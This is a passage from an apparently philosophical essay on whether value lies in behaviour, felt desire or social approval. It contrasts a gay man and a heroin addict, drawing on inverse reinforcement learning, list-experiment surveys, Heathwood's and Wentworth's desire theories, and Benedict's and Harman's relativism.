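Most people would reject the last two explanations as contrived, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that the common scientific practice of preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule them out. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. All three explanations of the addict are among the simplest available, because a programmer who already has a description of the behaviour needs very little extra code to produce any of them. With a few more instructions,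 the programmer can also reverse both the reward function and the planner in any explanation. The new explanation gives the person the opposite desires but predicts the same behaviour and is almost as simple.

This result depends on a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly, as ordinary languages can. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without claiming a proof, that the explanation most people would find reasonable is more complex than the contrived ones. It would have to specify a person's biases in detail, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what he will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what he will pay for wine.

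In their poker example, Alice holds three kings and two tens, a very strong hand. Only a pair of tens in Bob's hand would beat her, but Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls, matching his bet so that the better hand wins, instead of folding and giving up the pot. She may want the money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have inferred from his confidence that she will probably lose. Calling is a sensible way to pursue either goal, even though the two goals are opposites in this hand.

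In real life, one could watch Alice when she already knew Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but point out that anyone who interprets a person this way is already assuming a lot about how people think. They call such assumptions normative because the assumptions concern what counts as wanting something sensibly and cannot come from observation alone. Revealed preference theory avoids the result by assuming that people choose rationally. A weaker assumption, common in inverse reinforcement learning, is that people make random mistakes but are more likely to choose an option the more they value it. This works badly when the mistakes are systematic. If an addict resolves every morning to stop and relapses every evening, an observer using this assumption will conclude that the addict wants to relapse. Other researchers build in particular biases, such as giving too much weight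 to immediate rewards, so the observer can count some relapses as errors.

An observer could reach a definite answer with any of these assumptions, but which one he chooses may determine how he judges the paired cases. He might treat the addict's purchases as bad planning and the gay man's marriage as a response to fear. A member of the gay man's church might treat the marriage as what he really wants and his occasional affairs as bad planning. Neither could refute the other by pointing to what the men do. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people often agree about who is behaving irrationally, and they attribute this agreement to shared assumptions. They also cite evidence that such judgments vary between cultures, so an observer may apply his own society's norms in deciding what counts as a mistake.

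An appendix to the same paper considers people whose behaviour someone has changed with propaganda, drug injections or brain surgery. An observer can say that such a person has new desires and pursues them rationally, or that he has kept his old desires but lost the ability to pursue them. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour. To prefer the second, Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume that the new desires are very unlikely to be the person's real ones.

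The proof allows for planners that no psychologist would take seriously, so it does not show that ordinary guesses about what people want are usually wrong. An observer may be right to rule out that the addict is secretly trying to avoid heroin and failing every time. But he is relying on assumptions about human beings, and he should be able to state them.

### Asking without finding out who answered

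Survey researchers make a more modest assumption, that people conceal less when nobody can connect them with their answers. They randomly assign people to answer the same question with or without this protection, then use the difference between the two groups' answers to estimate how much people were hiding. In Kuran's terms, the protection removes reputational utility.

Anonymity alone may not be enough, because people may not trust it. A list experiment gives them more protection. Researchers show one group a list of ordinary statements and ask how many are true of them, but not which. A second group gets the same list with a sensitive statement added. Suppose the average count is 2.10 in the first group and 2.25 in the second. If people were assigned to the groups at random, the ordinary statements should contribute about 2.10 to both averages, and the sensitive statement the other 0.15.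 Each person for whom the sensitive statement is true adds one to the second group's total, so it is true of about 15% of that group.

The researchers learn this about the group without learning it about any individual. A person who answers "3" might or might not be counting the sensitive statement. Only someone who reports that none or all of the statements are true reveals his answer to it. The method still assumes that people count honestly and that adding the sensitive statement doesn't change how they treat the others.

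Coffman, Coffman and Ericson (2017), in *The Size of the LGBT Population and the Magnitude of Antigay Sentiment*, used a list experiment to measure how much Americans conceal their sexual orientation. They recruited 2,516 people online in November 2012 and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group reported how many of four ordinary statements were true of them, then answered directly whether they considered themselves heterosexual. The other group reported how many of five statements were true, the same four statements plus "I consider myself to be heterosexual". Even the direct question was anonymous, and participants answered it on their own computers.

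The researchers chose ordinary statements that seldom go together. For example, older people are more likely to agree that they remember where they were on the day of the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, while younger people are more likely to agree that they played a lot of video games as children. Choosing statements this way kept the counts away from zero and five, where the method gives no protection, and made the estimates more precise.

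| Answer | Asked directly | Estimated from the list |
|---|---|---|
| Not heterosexual | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Has had a same-sex sexual experience | 17.2% | 27.4% |
| Attracted to the same sex | 13.9% | 15.3% |
| Would not be happy with an openly gay manager | 16.2% | 27.0% |
| Hiring discrimination should not be illegal | 14.4% | 24.7% |

The extra protection greatly changed what people reported about their identity and experience. Among Christians, the estimated share who were not heterosexual rose from 8% to 21%, while among people with no religion it hardly changed, as would be expected if the participants with the most to lose were hiding the most. But list experiments are imprecise because the ordinary statements add a lot of random variation. The 7.3-point rise in non-heterosexual identity has a margin of error of about 7 points. The sample was also young, educated and liberal, so the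 percentages do not describe Americans in general.

Reports of attraction, the measure most relevant to felt desire, barely changed. The 1.3-point rise could easily be due to chance, although the data do not rule out a rise of 8 points. Coffman and colleagues suggest that some participants may have taken the question to mean attraction only to the same sex. They also found that list experiments work better when the sensitive answer is "no", but for this question it was "yes". The experiment is therefore good evidence that people conceal how they identify and what they have done, but much weaker evidence that they conceal their attractions.

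Some participants were afraid to say that they were gay, and the lower rows of the table show that others were concealing hostility to gay people. A theorist who treats social approval as evidence about value therefore faces the same problem as one who relies on desire, because people also misreport what they approve of. They may also exaggerate their disapproval. In a later round with 2,881 participants, 18.0% said directly that they would prefer openly gay, lesbian or transgender people not to work closely with children, but the list estimate was only 8.7%.

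To check whether the lists themselves were producing such differences, Coffman and colleagues tested eight statements that nobody should want to hide. Seven showed no significant shift, but the eighth, about having a birthday on an odd-numbered day, shifted by 11.3 points. This casts some doubt on the 10.8-point shift for the question about a gay manager, because the researchers had paired both with the same ordinary statements. However, those ordinary statements produced no significant shift when paired with a question about contact lenses, and a separate question about working with a gay colleague shifted by 9.7 points, so the birthday result may have been a fluke.

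### When people misjudge what others think

People can also hide their views because they misjudge everyone else's, like the women in Bicchieri's veil example. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) tested this with 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia. The men attended in groups of about 30 from the same part of the city, and on average each knew about half of the others in his group. In an anonymous survey on their phones, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men then guessed how many others in the room had agreed, with a prize for the closest guess. The average guess was 63%.

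The researchers told a random half of the men how many in their session had actually agreed. Every man then chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matched women with jobs. Of the men who had not been told the true figure, 23.5% chose the service, compared with 32.0% of those who had. Most of the increase came from men who had underestimated their neighbours' support, among whom sign-ups rose from 21.4% to 33.5%.

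Three to five months later, the researchers telephoned the men. Among those who had seen the true figure, 16.2% said their wives had since applied for a job outside the home, compared with 5.8% of the others. For job interviews, the shares were 5.8% and 1.1%. Employment outside the home was only slightly higher, at 9.4% against 7.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These figures come from the husbands' own reports, and the researchers lost about a quarter of the sample before the call.

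The men might have said they approved of women working because they thought the researchers wanted to hear it. To check, Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed about 1,500 Saudi men nationwide and gave half of them a list experiment, which conceals individual answers. Agreement was 82% with direct questions and 80% with the list, so the men were apparently willing to state their view in an anonymous survey. Their view stayed hidden in daily life because they seldom discussed the subject, and those who discussed it least misjudged others' views the most.

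Another team asked male and female students at King Saud University in Riyadh the same questions. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* reports that these students also underestimated how many others supported women's employment. The results differed markedly when the questions concerned how women's work affects the family, so the original finding may not extend to opinions about working mothers.

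A husband who says women should be allowed to work may still prefer his own wife to stay at home, and his opinion does not reveal whether she wants a job. A further experiment came closer to measuring women's own wishes. A company offered about 300 women who had applied for survey work a choice between making calls from home and interviewing people in shopping malls for 20% more pay. Only 18% chose the malls, but the figure was 15 percentage points higher when the company first told the women that most young married men supported women's employment. Many who would otherwise have chosen to work from home were evidently responding in part to what they thought men believed, though an employer who looked only at their choices might have concluded that they preferred being at home.

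### Putting a price on shame and pride

Removing an audience shows whether reputation affects a choice, but not how much people care about their reputation. Butera, Metcalfe and colleagues (2022) developed a monetary measure of this in *Measuring the Welfare Effects of Shame and Pride*. In experiments on exercise and charitable giving, they asked people how much they would pay to have each of several possible levels of their performance revealed to others or kept private.

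Suppose a woman would pay $3 to have her gym tell its members that she came twenty times this month, and $4 to stop it from telling them that she came only once. In this invented example, pride is worth $3 to her and avoiding shame is worth $4. Both amounts belong in the reputational row of Kuran's division, and she can state them without saying how much she enjoys exercise.

In all the experiments, people did more of the desirable activity when others would hear about it. But this publicity left people who performed well significantly better off and people who performed badly significantly worse off. A gym that looked only at attendance would count the scheme as a success and overlook the members who came more often because they dreaded the announcement.

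Fries (2023) reanalysed the data from the charity experiment, in which students in a classroom, volunteers in a laboratory and people online worked at a task. *Replication Report* reproduced the original results and confirmed that they were robust. This makes an error in the analysis less likely, but Fries did not collect new data, so the report does not show whether other people would respond in the same way.

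Extending prices for gym attendance to the gay man's situation would be risky. A few dollars may be a fair measure of embarrassment about exercise, but a man who could lose his family and his job might give everything he had to keep his secret. How much he can pay also depends on his wealth, so a poor man who offers $50 for silence may be more afraid than a rich man who offers $5,000.

### Honest answers about both men

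All these methods work best when people hide a desire because they fear what others would do. They help much less when someone has internalized the norm, because a man who is ashamed of his attraction to men is still ashamed when he answers an anonymous survey. He may deny the attraction because he cannot admit it to himself, or he may admit it and add, sincerely, that he wishes it would go away.

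Uncovering a hidden attitude does not show that it deserves more weight than what people say openly. Coffman and colleagues found both concealed gay identity and concealed hostility to gay managers. Someone who thinks that hidden attitudes reveal a person's true values, and that true values deserve respect, would have to respect both. Researchers could also use a list experiment to detect hidden cravings for heroin in the same way, but if they found many, few people would conclude that heroin was good for those who craved it.

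Even a survey that everyone answered fully and truthfully would not distinguish the gay man from the addict, because each would report a strong desire he wishes he didn't have.

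## Value as felt desire

In *General Theory of Value* (1926), the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry held that a thing acquires value when someone takes an interest in it, just as an object becomes a target when someone aims at it. By an interest he meant any attitude for or against a thing, such as wanting, enjoying, fearing or hating it. In one of his examples, the silence of a desert has no value until a traveller finds it frightening, and then its value is negative. On this theory, an observer who knew everything that the gay man and the addict felt could say what had value for them without knowing anything else.

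By this definition, heroin has value because the addict craves it. But his wish to be rid of the craving is also an interest, so a life without heroin has value too. Likewise, the gay man's attraction gives value to what he desires, and his wish to lose the attraction gives value to losing it. Perry's theory allows for the conflict in each man, but his definition of value does not resolve it by itself.

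In *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, Chris Heathwood traces the idea that value comes from desire back at least to Spinoza, who claimed that people call things good because they desire them, not the other way round. Most recent philosophers who share this outlook make a narrower claim, about well-being only. According to Mariqueo-Russell's *A Defence of the Desire Theory of Well-being* (2023), their theories agree that getting what one desires is the only thing that in itself makes one better off, and failing to get it is the only thing that in itself makes one worse off. They also agree that the benefit or harm is proportional to the strength of the desire. These theorists still have to decide which desires count.

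### Choosing something and being attracted to it

*Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (Heathwood, 2019) begins with a story from the philosopher Justin Gosling. After a morning's work indoors, Gosling longs for a walk in the country. As he gets up to go, a note arrives from an acquaintance who is deeply depressed and wants company. Gosling goes to him with a sinking heart, and later says that he did not want to visit him at all. A listener might object that nobody forced Gosling to go, so he must have wanted the visit more than the walk.

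Both remarks sound true, and Heathwood concludes that "want" has two senses. In the behavioural sense, people want whatever they are disposed to try to get, so anyone who does something voluntarily wanted to do it. In the genuine-attraction sense, they want only what appeals to them and what they can view with some enthusiasm. Gosling wanted to make the visit in the behavioural sense but was attracted only to the walk. Behavioural desire is close to revealed preference, and genuine attraction is close to felt desire.

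Heathwood argues that only genuine attraction bears on well-being, because a theory that counts behavioural desires implies that people benefit when they do not seem to. In one of his examples, a man gives up the last slice of pizza, much as Sen's guest leaves the last apple. He tells his friend that he is full and never regrets his choice, but he craves the slice all evening. In the behavioural sense, he got what he most wanted, so he sacrificed nothing. If only attraction counts, he did make a sacrifice, because he missed something he wanted badly.

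Other cases have the same structure:

- A man is in a strange state that makes him turn on any radio he finds switched off. He gets nothing out of it, but he satisfies a behavioural desire every time.
- A smoker spends a miserable month resisting cigarettes, then dies of an unrelated aneurysm. He got what he most wanted all month, in the behavioural sense, yet the month was bad for him and brought him no later reward.
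- A museum visitor called Lois overhears someone say how horrible it would be to be eaten by a dinosaur, and agrees. She would pay more to avoid this than to get almost anything else she wants that day. The desire is therefore very strong in the behavioural sense, and she satisfies it, but her day is no better than if she had heard nothing.

None of these people is attracted to what they get, so Heathwood's theory gives the expected answer in each case. It also avoids problems with some simpler fixes. Excluding all desires about other people would imply that a fan gains nothing when her team wins. Excluding all desires that come from a person's ideals would imply that a man gains nothing from giving up the pizza, even if he is delighted to see his friend enjoy it. Mariqueo-Russell explains self-sacrifice differently, by denying that desires always motivate in proportion to their strength.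 A person can then act on the weaker of two desires and end up worse off. But this does not explain why the man with the radios gets no benefit.

Heathwood considers the objection that his theory excludes too much, since winning may seem good for a being that plays chess to win but feels no attraction to anything. He thinks that people who find this plausible are probably picturing Spock from *Star Trek*, who does have feelings, when they should be picturing Deep Blue, the chess computer. This reply will not convince a reader who believes that achievement is good for people whether or not they care about it.

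A more general argument for counting attraction comes from the philosopher Peter Railton, who held that whatever is good for a person must be able to engage him in some way, at least if he is rational and aware. This principle supports the gay man whose relatives assure him that marrying a woman would be good for him, even though the prospect does not appeal to him. But sobriety may not appeal to the addict either, so the same principle could be used to argue that sobriety is not good for him.

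### Imagining and yearning

Wentworth turns a similar idea into a method in *Human Values ≠ Goodness*. A person finds out what he values by imagining something and noticing whether he yearns for it and feels he would be more complete with it. Wentworth's own results include a great night of dancing, watching the city alone from his balcony, and a mathematical theory of the internal structure of minds. Imagining the theory at first made him wince, because he had tried and failed to produce one. He felt the yearning only when he set this aside and imagined the finished work.

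The method is therefore fallible, and Wentworth says that people often misjudge what they value. He warns that love between parents and children, or between spouses, can be so strong that a person arranges their whole life around it and discovers years later that they also cared about other things. Yearning is only a way to measure values. When a commenter asked whether values were the feelings themselves, Wentworth said no and explained that, loosely speaking, they are the things in the world that trigger those feelings.

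Other commenters named things the measure seems to miss. One cared enormously about having a room to sleep in but felt almost nothing when thinking about it. Another observed that a new relationship produces far more yearning than the same relationship ten years later, when it may be worth much more. Imagining the loss of the room or the partner might bring out the missing feelings, and one commenter proposed that fear and disgust are also signals about values. But a theorist who accepts these signals must decide whether the gay man's disgust at himself counts as one.

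Wentworth recommends keeping whatever parts of conventional morality help people to satisfy their values over the long run, rather than doing whatever they yearn for at the moment. He describes a type of person he calls Albert, who notices that conventional morality doesn't match his own values and rejects all of it. One Albert has little empathy, cheats whenever it is convenient and is surprised when people who trust one another exclude him. Another thinks only of the present and is broke within a few years. Others end up in prison because they ignored authority, or very ill because they ignored rules about cleanliness.

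Wentworth's answer about the twelve-year-old girl's clothes suggests that he counts a yearning as a value even if it came from the person's culture. He wants to exclude cases where someone tells himself he values a thing because he should, but doesn't feel the yearning.

The gay man's attraction easily passes this test, and so does the addict's craving. Wentworth accepts that drugs can overwrite a person's values, and he compares cultural influence to heroin. He says people usually want to avoid having their values overwritten, judging by their current values, but once it has happened they have no particular reason, from their own point of view, to undo it. His remark was mainly about culture, and he may not have meant all of it to apply to addiction. If he did, a man who has never tried heroin has a good reason to refuse it, but loses that reason once he is addicted. Most people would say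 the addict has more reason than anyone to want a change.

### Craving without liking

One possible difference between the two men is that the addict craves heroin but does not enjoy it. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson distinguish liking, the pleasure of getting something, from wanting, the pull that makes a thing, or a reminder of it such as a needle, seize a person's attention and draw him towards it. Wanting and liking usually occur together but depend on partly different systems in the brain. Wanting depends heavily on dopamine, while liking depends more on small regions that respond to the brain's own opioids.

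Much of the evidence comes from animals. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine will starve with food in front of them, but if researchers put sugar in their mouths, they still make the licking movements that normally accompany a pleasant taste. Mice with unusually high dopamine work harder for a sweet reward without showing more signs of enjoying it. Berridge and Robinson propose that repeated drug use makes the wanting system increasingly sensitive, so that craving grows while pleasure stays the same or fades. In a small 1991 experiment, R. J. Lamb and colleagues found that people with a history of heroin use would press a lever thousands of times for a dose of morphine so weak that they rated it no differently from a placebo.

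The distinction between wanting and liking is well supported, but it separates only some addicts from the gay man. Heroin acts on the kind of receptors that help produce liking, and many users report intense pleasure, at least at first. Someone six months into an addiction may still like the drug they crave, though after twenty years they may only crave it. The gay man might also fail the test if shame spoils every encounter he has with another man. He would then want something he does not enjoy, and the test would count against his attraction because the social norm had made him ashamed of it.

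On Wentworth's method only yearning matters, so an addict's yearning for a dose counts even if the dose will disappoint him. A theorist who discounts that yearning because no pleasure follows has changed the theory by making enjoyment the test of value instead of desire.

Heathwood's account can make some use of the distinction. He suggests that some addicts take their drug without gusto, much as the man with the radios flips switches, and that they desire it only in the behavioural sense. Joyless craving is harder to classify. The addict feels it, so it is more than a disposition to act, but he may not find anything about heroin appealing. If Heathwood requires some appeal, he can discount this craving and still count the gay man's attraction.

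### When the attraction is real

Heathwood considers the possibility that heroin really does appeal to the addict when he discusses a case from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagines giving someone an addictive drug that makes them wake every morning with a very strong desire for another injection. The supply is ample, the injection is neither pleasant nor painful, and the rest of the person's life goes on as before. Parfit thought it absurd to say that he had done this person a favour by giving them a desire they can satisfy every day.

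Heathwood agrees that the person does not benefit if the drug holds no appeal for him. But if he is attracted to its effects and goes on liking them, Heathwood thinks he benefits, even if he wishes he were not addicted. If the addiction involves no illness, rising doses or neglected duties, the case is more like introducing someone to a new food or hobby that he comes to love. Heathwood also accepts that a heroin addict may come to find the ritual of preparing and injecting the drug appealing in itself, and that performing it then does him some good.

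Parfit's own remedy was to count only people's preferences about their lives as a whole. The addict probably prefers a life without the drug, even if it contains fewer satisfied desires. But a gay man who hates his attraction may also prefer a life without it. Heathwood adds that the remedy brings back the problem of self-sacrifice. Someone who diverts a runaway trolley onto himself to save five strangers prefers the life in which he dies, and it is hard to believe that this life is best for him.

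A theorist can instead appeal to satisfaction over the long run. Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, distinguishes what is good in itself from what is good all things considered. A thirsty man who drinks from a polluted river gets something good in itself, but he becomes ill, and the illness frustrates many of his other desires. On the simple theory that Heathwood defends there, the value of a life to the person living it is

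*W* = (total intensity of satisfied desires) − (total intensity of frustrated desires)

A desire counts as satisfied only while the person has the thing and still wants it. The following invented totals for one year show how the theory might apply to the paired cases:

| | Society condemns the desire | Society does not |
|---|---|---|
| Addict who uses heroin | 60 − 90 = −30 | 65 − 75 = −10 |
| Addict who stops | 50 − 30 = 20 | 55 − 25 = 30 |
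| Gay man with a partner | 70 − 90 = −20 | 90 − 10 = 80 |
| Gay man alone | 30 − 40 = −10 | 35 − 40 = −5 |

In the society that condemns them, the gay man and the addict both do better without what they desire. A cruel enough society can make this true of any desire by punishing people who satisfy it. A theorist who considered only the long-run total would therefore have much the same reason to advise the gay man to stay alone as to advise the addict to stop. Without the condemnation, however, the gay man is far better off with a partner, while the addict is still better off without heroin. The theorist can therefore say that condemnation causes most of the gay man's frustration and that heroin causes most of the addict's.

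This is the best answer a theorist who relies only on felt desire can give, and it probably fits most real cases. But it depends on facts about heroin that could change. Some of the harm comes from prison and contaminated supplies, and doctors in Switzerland have prescribed pure heroin to long-term addicts since the 1990s, often with good results for their health. As an addict's situation comes closer to the one Parfit imagined, the theorist has less reason to call the desire bad for him. The total also improves, disturbingly, if heroin destroys the addict's other desires, because his daughter's absence no longer counts against it once he stops caring whether he sees her.

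The commenter who helped sick friends without enthusiasm poses a different problem. Heathwood can say that delivering groceries does the commenter no good in itself, just as the visit did Gosling no good. This is plausible because his theory concerns only well-being. Wentworth has more to explain because he offers an account of a person's values, and the commenter sincerely considers helping friends one of their values.

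Wentworth allows that people should work on things they don't yearn for if these lead to things they do yearn for. The commenter might feel nothing about the shopping but long for the friend to recover. *Attraction, Description and the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Welfare* proposes that a desire bears on well-being if something about its object attracts the person. By this test, the friend's relief might be the attractive part. But a tired or depressed person may feel nothing even about that, and still be right to say he values helping his friends.

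### The sadist

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often writes about ethics on LessWrong, raised the case of the sadist against Wentworth's theory. He wrote that if the theory really implied that the sadist should obey the rule against torturing animals only for the sake of more torture later, it contradicted many people's moral intuitions. He doubted he could prove it wrong, because he considers the nature of morality a hard problem, but he thought Wentworth should be less confident and warn inexperienced readers that the view was controversial.

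Wentworth first gave the practical reply that other people hate animal torture and he would probably want to keep them as friends. He then considered a world in which nearly everyone enjoyed torturing animals, and said that the people in it should, by their own values, do a great deal of it. He thought people resist this conclusion mostly for stupid reasons, because they want their own values to be the one true good for everybody.

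The practical reply works only for a sadist who wants such friends and might be caught. The reply about the imagined world depends on the phrase "according to their own values". If "should" means only "would best satisfy one's own values", the conclusion is nearly a tautology. Wei Dai objects that there seems to be another sense in which the sadist should not torture anything, and Wentworth's answer does not explain that sense.

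When another commenter asked about people who gain by harming others, Wentworth answered that most people dislike doing this. He would wish the exceptions luck in fulfilling their values but also try to stop them, because he wants other people to fulfil theirs. Someone called this incoherent, since everyone else would be safer if sociopaths never discovered what they valued. Wentworth replied that misleading people about their own values was deeply wrong by his values, and that deception in a good cause usually backfires. Another participant suggested letting the sadist enjoy simulated torture while preventing him from hurting real animals.

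These positions are consistent, but they make the animals' safety depend on what powerful people happen to want. In the world where nearly everyone is a sadist, few people would try to stop the torture. A theorist can avoid this by counting the animals' desires too. On Perry's definition, any interest confers value, and an animal's wish to escape is an interest. The torture then has value for the sadist and negative value for the animal, and the theorist needs a way to weigh the two.

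The main reply to the objection keeps the sadist's benefit separate from any moral judgment. Heathwood imagines a terrorist who hates children, wants nothing more than to see them suffer and succeeds in a long campaign of terror. He accepts that this man is well off. But a theory of well-being does not imply that it is good that he is well off, or that anyone should let him continue. Heathwood thinks the man's well-being explains part of our outrage, because it is maddening that such a terrible man is doing well. Someone who denied that the terrorist was well off could not explain this injustice.

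I find this convincing as a reply about well-being. But Heathwood also holds that a benefit to a person gives that person a reason to pursue it, so he accepts that the terrorist has some reason to carry on. Other people need not share that reason, and there may be far stronger moral reasons against carrying on. Still, some readers will think that a child's suffering never gives anyone any reason to cause it.

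The reply is not enough for a utilitarian who judges actions by adding up the satisfaction of everyone's preferences. Suppose that torturing one person reduces his satisfaction by 100 units and gives each of 200 spectators 1 unit. The total is 200 − 100 = 100, so the utilitarian has to judge the torture an improvement. The economist John Harsanyi, who defended this kind of utilitarianism in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behavior* (1977), avoided the result by excluding antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. With the spectators' gains excluded, the total is −100.

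Excluding the sadist's preferences looks ad hoc, because Harsanyi also endorsed preference autonomy, the principle that a person's own wants and preferences are the ultimate test of what is good or bad for that person. The sadist's preferences are as much his own as anyone else's are theirs. If a theorist may remove some preferences because the total would otherwise be repugnant, the gay man's neighbours may ask for his to be removed too.

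Harsanyi excluded hostile preferences because he thought that utilitarians care about other people's preferences out of goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person cannot require helping him to hurt another. On this view, the sadist remains a member of the moral community, but his hostile preferences do not count in deciding what the community should promote. Heathwood finds it unclear whether Harsanyi meant to exclude these preferences from the sadist's own well-being or only from the social total. The argument from goodwill supports only the exclusion from the total. That exclusion is compatible with preference autonomy, because the sadist may still benefit from what he enjoys.

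Harsanyi therefore has a reason for the exclusion, but it is a moral premise about goodwill, which he could not have found by measuring how strongly people desire things. The premise also leaves hard cases. Harsanyi can exclude as malice the preference of neighbours who want the gay man to give up men because they hate him, but other neighbours want it because they sincerely believe it would save him. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed a broader filter, which would exclude all preferences about what other people should have or do. It would exclude the preferences of both groups, but also a mother's wish that her gay son find a partner. Neither filter would exclude the addict's craving, because it concerns his own life and is not directed against anyone.

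## Goodness as what a society endorses

Almost every society condemns people who torture others for pleasure. A theorist who finds no reason to condemn the sadist based on the strength of people's desires might therefore appeal to social approval instead. On the simplest version of this view, "good" means "approved by the society in question", so the same act can be good in one country and bad in another.

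The American anthropologist Ruth Benedict came close to this view in *Anthropology and the Abnormal* (1934). She called morality "a convenient term for socially approved habits", and thought that "it is morally good" and "it is habitual" had historically meant the same thing. She compared cultures with languages. Each language uses only a few of the sounds people can make. Similarly, each society selects from the possible ways of living, largely by historical accident, and treats people who fit the selection as normal. On the Melanesian island of Dobu, neighbours suspected one another of sorcery so constantly that no woman left her cooking pot unattended. One man there was cheerful and liked to help others, and everyone thought he was crazy.

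Homosexuality was one of Benedict's main examples. In many American Indian tribes, some men took up women's dress and work at puberty or later, and some of them married other men. They led in women's occupations, and certain tribes valued them as healers or organizers of social events. Benedict also cited Plato's *Republic* as evidence from ancient Greece, an odd choice because that dialogue would forbid sex between male lovers. She concluded that the troubles her own society blamed on homosexuality came from the conflict that condemnation created. Kikuchi and Fukui (2015), in *Examining How Culture Shapes the Concept of Abnormal*, point out that Benedict risked exposing her own lesbian sexuality by publishing this argument.

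Her conclusion fits the long-run comparison of the two men, in which condemnation caused most of the gay man's frustration and heroin caused most of the addict's. But the simple definition of goodness leaves out this difference. If "good" means "socially approved", heroin becomes good when the addict moves to a society that honours it, just as the gay man's relationships become good when he moves to one that honours them.

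Benedict also believed that most people take whatever shape their society gives them, and that they will be homosexual in a society that institutionalizes homosexuality. This is hard to reconcile with the many failed attempts to change sexual orientation. Her own examples mostly concern conduct and social roles, which a society may be able to change without changing whom people desire.

### Describing a code and giving it authority

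The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* distinguishes two senses of "morality". In the descriptive sense, a morality is a code of conduct that a society or group puts forward, or that an individual accepts. In the normative sense, it is the code that all rational people would put forward under specified conditions. An anthropologist can report that a society's code forbids love between men without having an opinion about whether people should obey it. To advise people to obey it, she would need the premise that people ought to follow their society's code, which she could not discover by fieldwork.

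In 1951, the anthropologist Clyde Kluckhohn defined a value as a conception of the desirable, held by a person or a group, that influences what they choose to do. He distinguished the desirable from what is merely desired. By this definition, an addict's craving for heroin is not a value, but his belief that he ought to live without the drug is. Likewise, if a gay man believes he ought to be rid of his attraction to men, the belief is a value and the attraction is not. Researchers can use the definition to decide what to record as a value, but not to judge whether either man's belief is right, because a conception of the desirable can be mistaken.

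In *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, Wentworth also describes what people are taught is good but denies that it settles what anyone ought to value. He learned from parents, teachers, religious figures, books and films that it was good to share, to follow rules and not to pick his nose. He thinks people usually mean these messages when they talk about goodness. He calls goodness a "memetic egregore", by which he means roughly a body of ideas that spreads from person to person without anyone being in charge of it.

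Benedict was less consistent. She recommended that societies tolerate unusual people more, and she thought the arrogant egoists whom Western society honoured were probably more "mentally warped" than many inmates of its institutions. Since her own society honoured these egoists, she seems to have judged them by some independent standard of health. She also allowed that research might uncover a minimum of right and wrong shared by all humans. Other anthropologists have moved further from relativism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* notes that anthropologists were never unanimous about it, and that some anthropologists' work for human rights has since made the discipline less relativist.

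### The dissenter

Suppose the gay man decides his society's norm is wrong, and says so. If "wrong" means "disapproved of by my society", he has contradicted himself, because his society approves of the norm. Every reformer would be mistaken until enough people agreed with him.

The remark is a problem for Wentworth's description, even though he doesn't tell the dissenter to obey. He holds that definitions of ordinary words are wrong unless they match how people use them, and dissenters use "good" to reject the messages around them. He could answer that a dissenter's complaint is also a message about what others should value, so it is part of goodness. But then goodness includes both the norm and the objection to it, and we still don't know what the dissenter means when he says his side is right.

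A relativist can reply that the dissenter is appealing to other parts of his society's code. A church that condemns homosexuality may also teach compassion, and the man may argue that compassion requires its members to leave him alone. Many reformers argue this way. However, a society could be consistently cruel, and a dissenter who said so would still think his criticism made sense.

The philosopher Gilbert Harman gave relativism a more careful form in *Una defensa del relativismo moral* (2015), the Spanish translation of an article that he had published in English in 1975. He compares "wrong" with "large". A dog may be large for a chihuahua but not for a dog, and it makes no sense to ask whether it is large without some comparison in mind. Similarly, Harman argues, it can be wrong of someone to do something only in relation to an implicit agreement. A group has such an agreement when each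 member intends to follow certain principles on the understanding that the others intend to follow them too. He writes a moral "ought" as a relation with four parts:

Ought(*A*, *D*, *C*, *M*)

This means roughly that, given the motives *M* and the considerations *C*, the agent *A* has the best reasons to do *D*. Harman hypothesizes that the relevant motives are intentions to keep the agreement.

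Harman applies this only to what he calls inner judgments, such as "he ought not to have done that" or "it was wrong of her to do it", and not to judgments that someone is evil or that an institution is unjust. He also leaves open whether some moralities are objectively better than others. The gay man can therefore call his society's laws unjust without contradicting himself. But Harman avoids the difficulty by leaving such judgments out of his theory, so a relativist who wants to explain them needs a further account.

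In *What Is Moral Relativism?* (1978), Harman adds that a moral demand applies to a person only if he accepts it (that is, intends to act on it) or fails to accept it only because of ignorance of the facts, poor reasoning or a mental defect. So if the gay man understands the facts, has thought the matter through and still rejects the norm, it doesn't bind him, however many of his neighbours endorse it. This is a great improvement on the simple view, but it shifts most of the authority from society to the individual. It also requires a standard for mental defects. Harman says the defect must be nonmoral, but the psychiatrists who listed homosexuality as a disorder presumably believed it was a defect of that kind.

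The same protection extends to people who do terrible things. Harman imagines a contented employee of a murder business who has learned since childhood to respect the "family" and despise everyone else. His job is to kill a bank manager, Bernard Ortcutt, and he has no reason not to. Harman thinks we can call the killer a criminal and an enemy, and call the murder terrible, but that we misuse language if we say it would be wrong of him to commit it. Neighbours who saw no reason to spare the gay man would be in the same position. He could call them cruel, but he could not say, in Harman's sense, that they ought to stop persecuting him.

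Harman supports this by observing that "it was wrong of Hitler to order the extermination of the Jews" sounds too weak. A simpler explanation could be that "wrong" is a mild word for genocide. Harman anticipates this objection and asks us to imagine that Stalin, another mass murderer, acted in anguish because he thought the alternative was even worse. It then sounds natural to say that it was wrong of him, although the crime is no smaller. Still, many people find the sentence about Hitler inadequate rather than false.

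### Belonging to two groups

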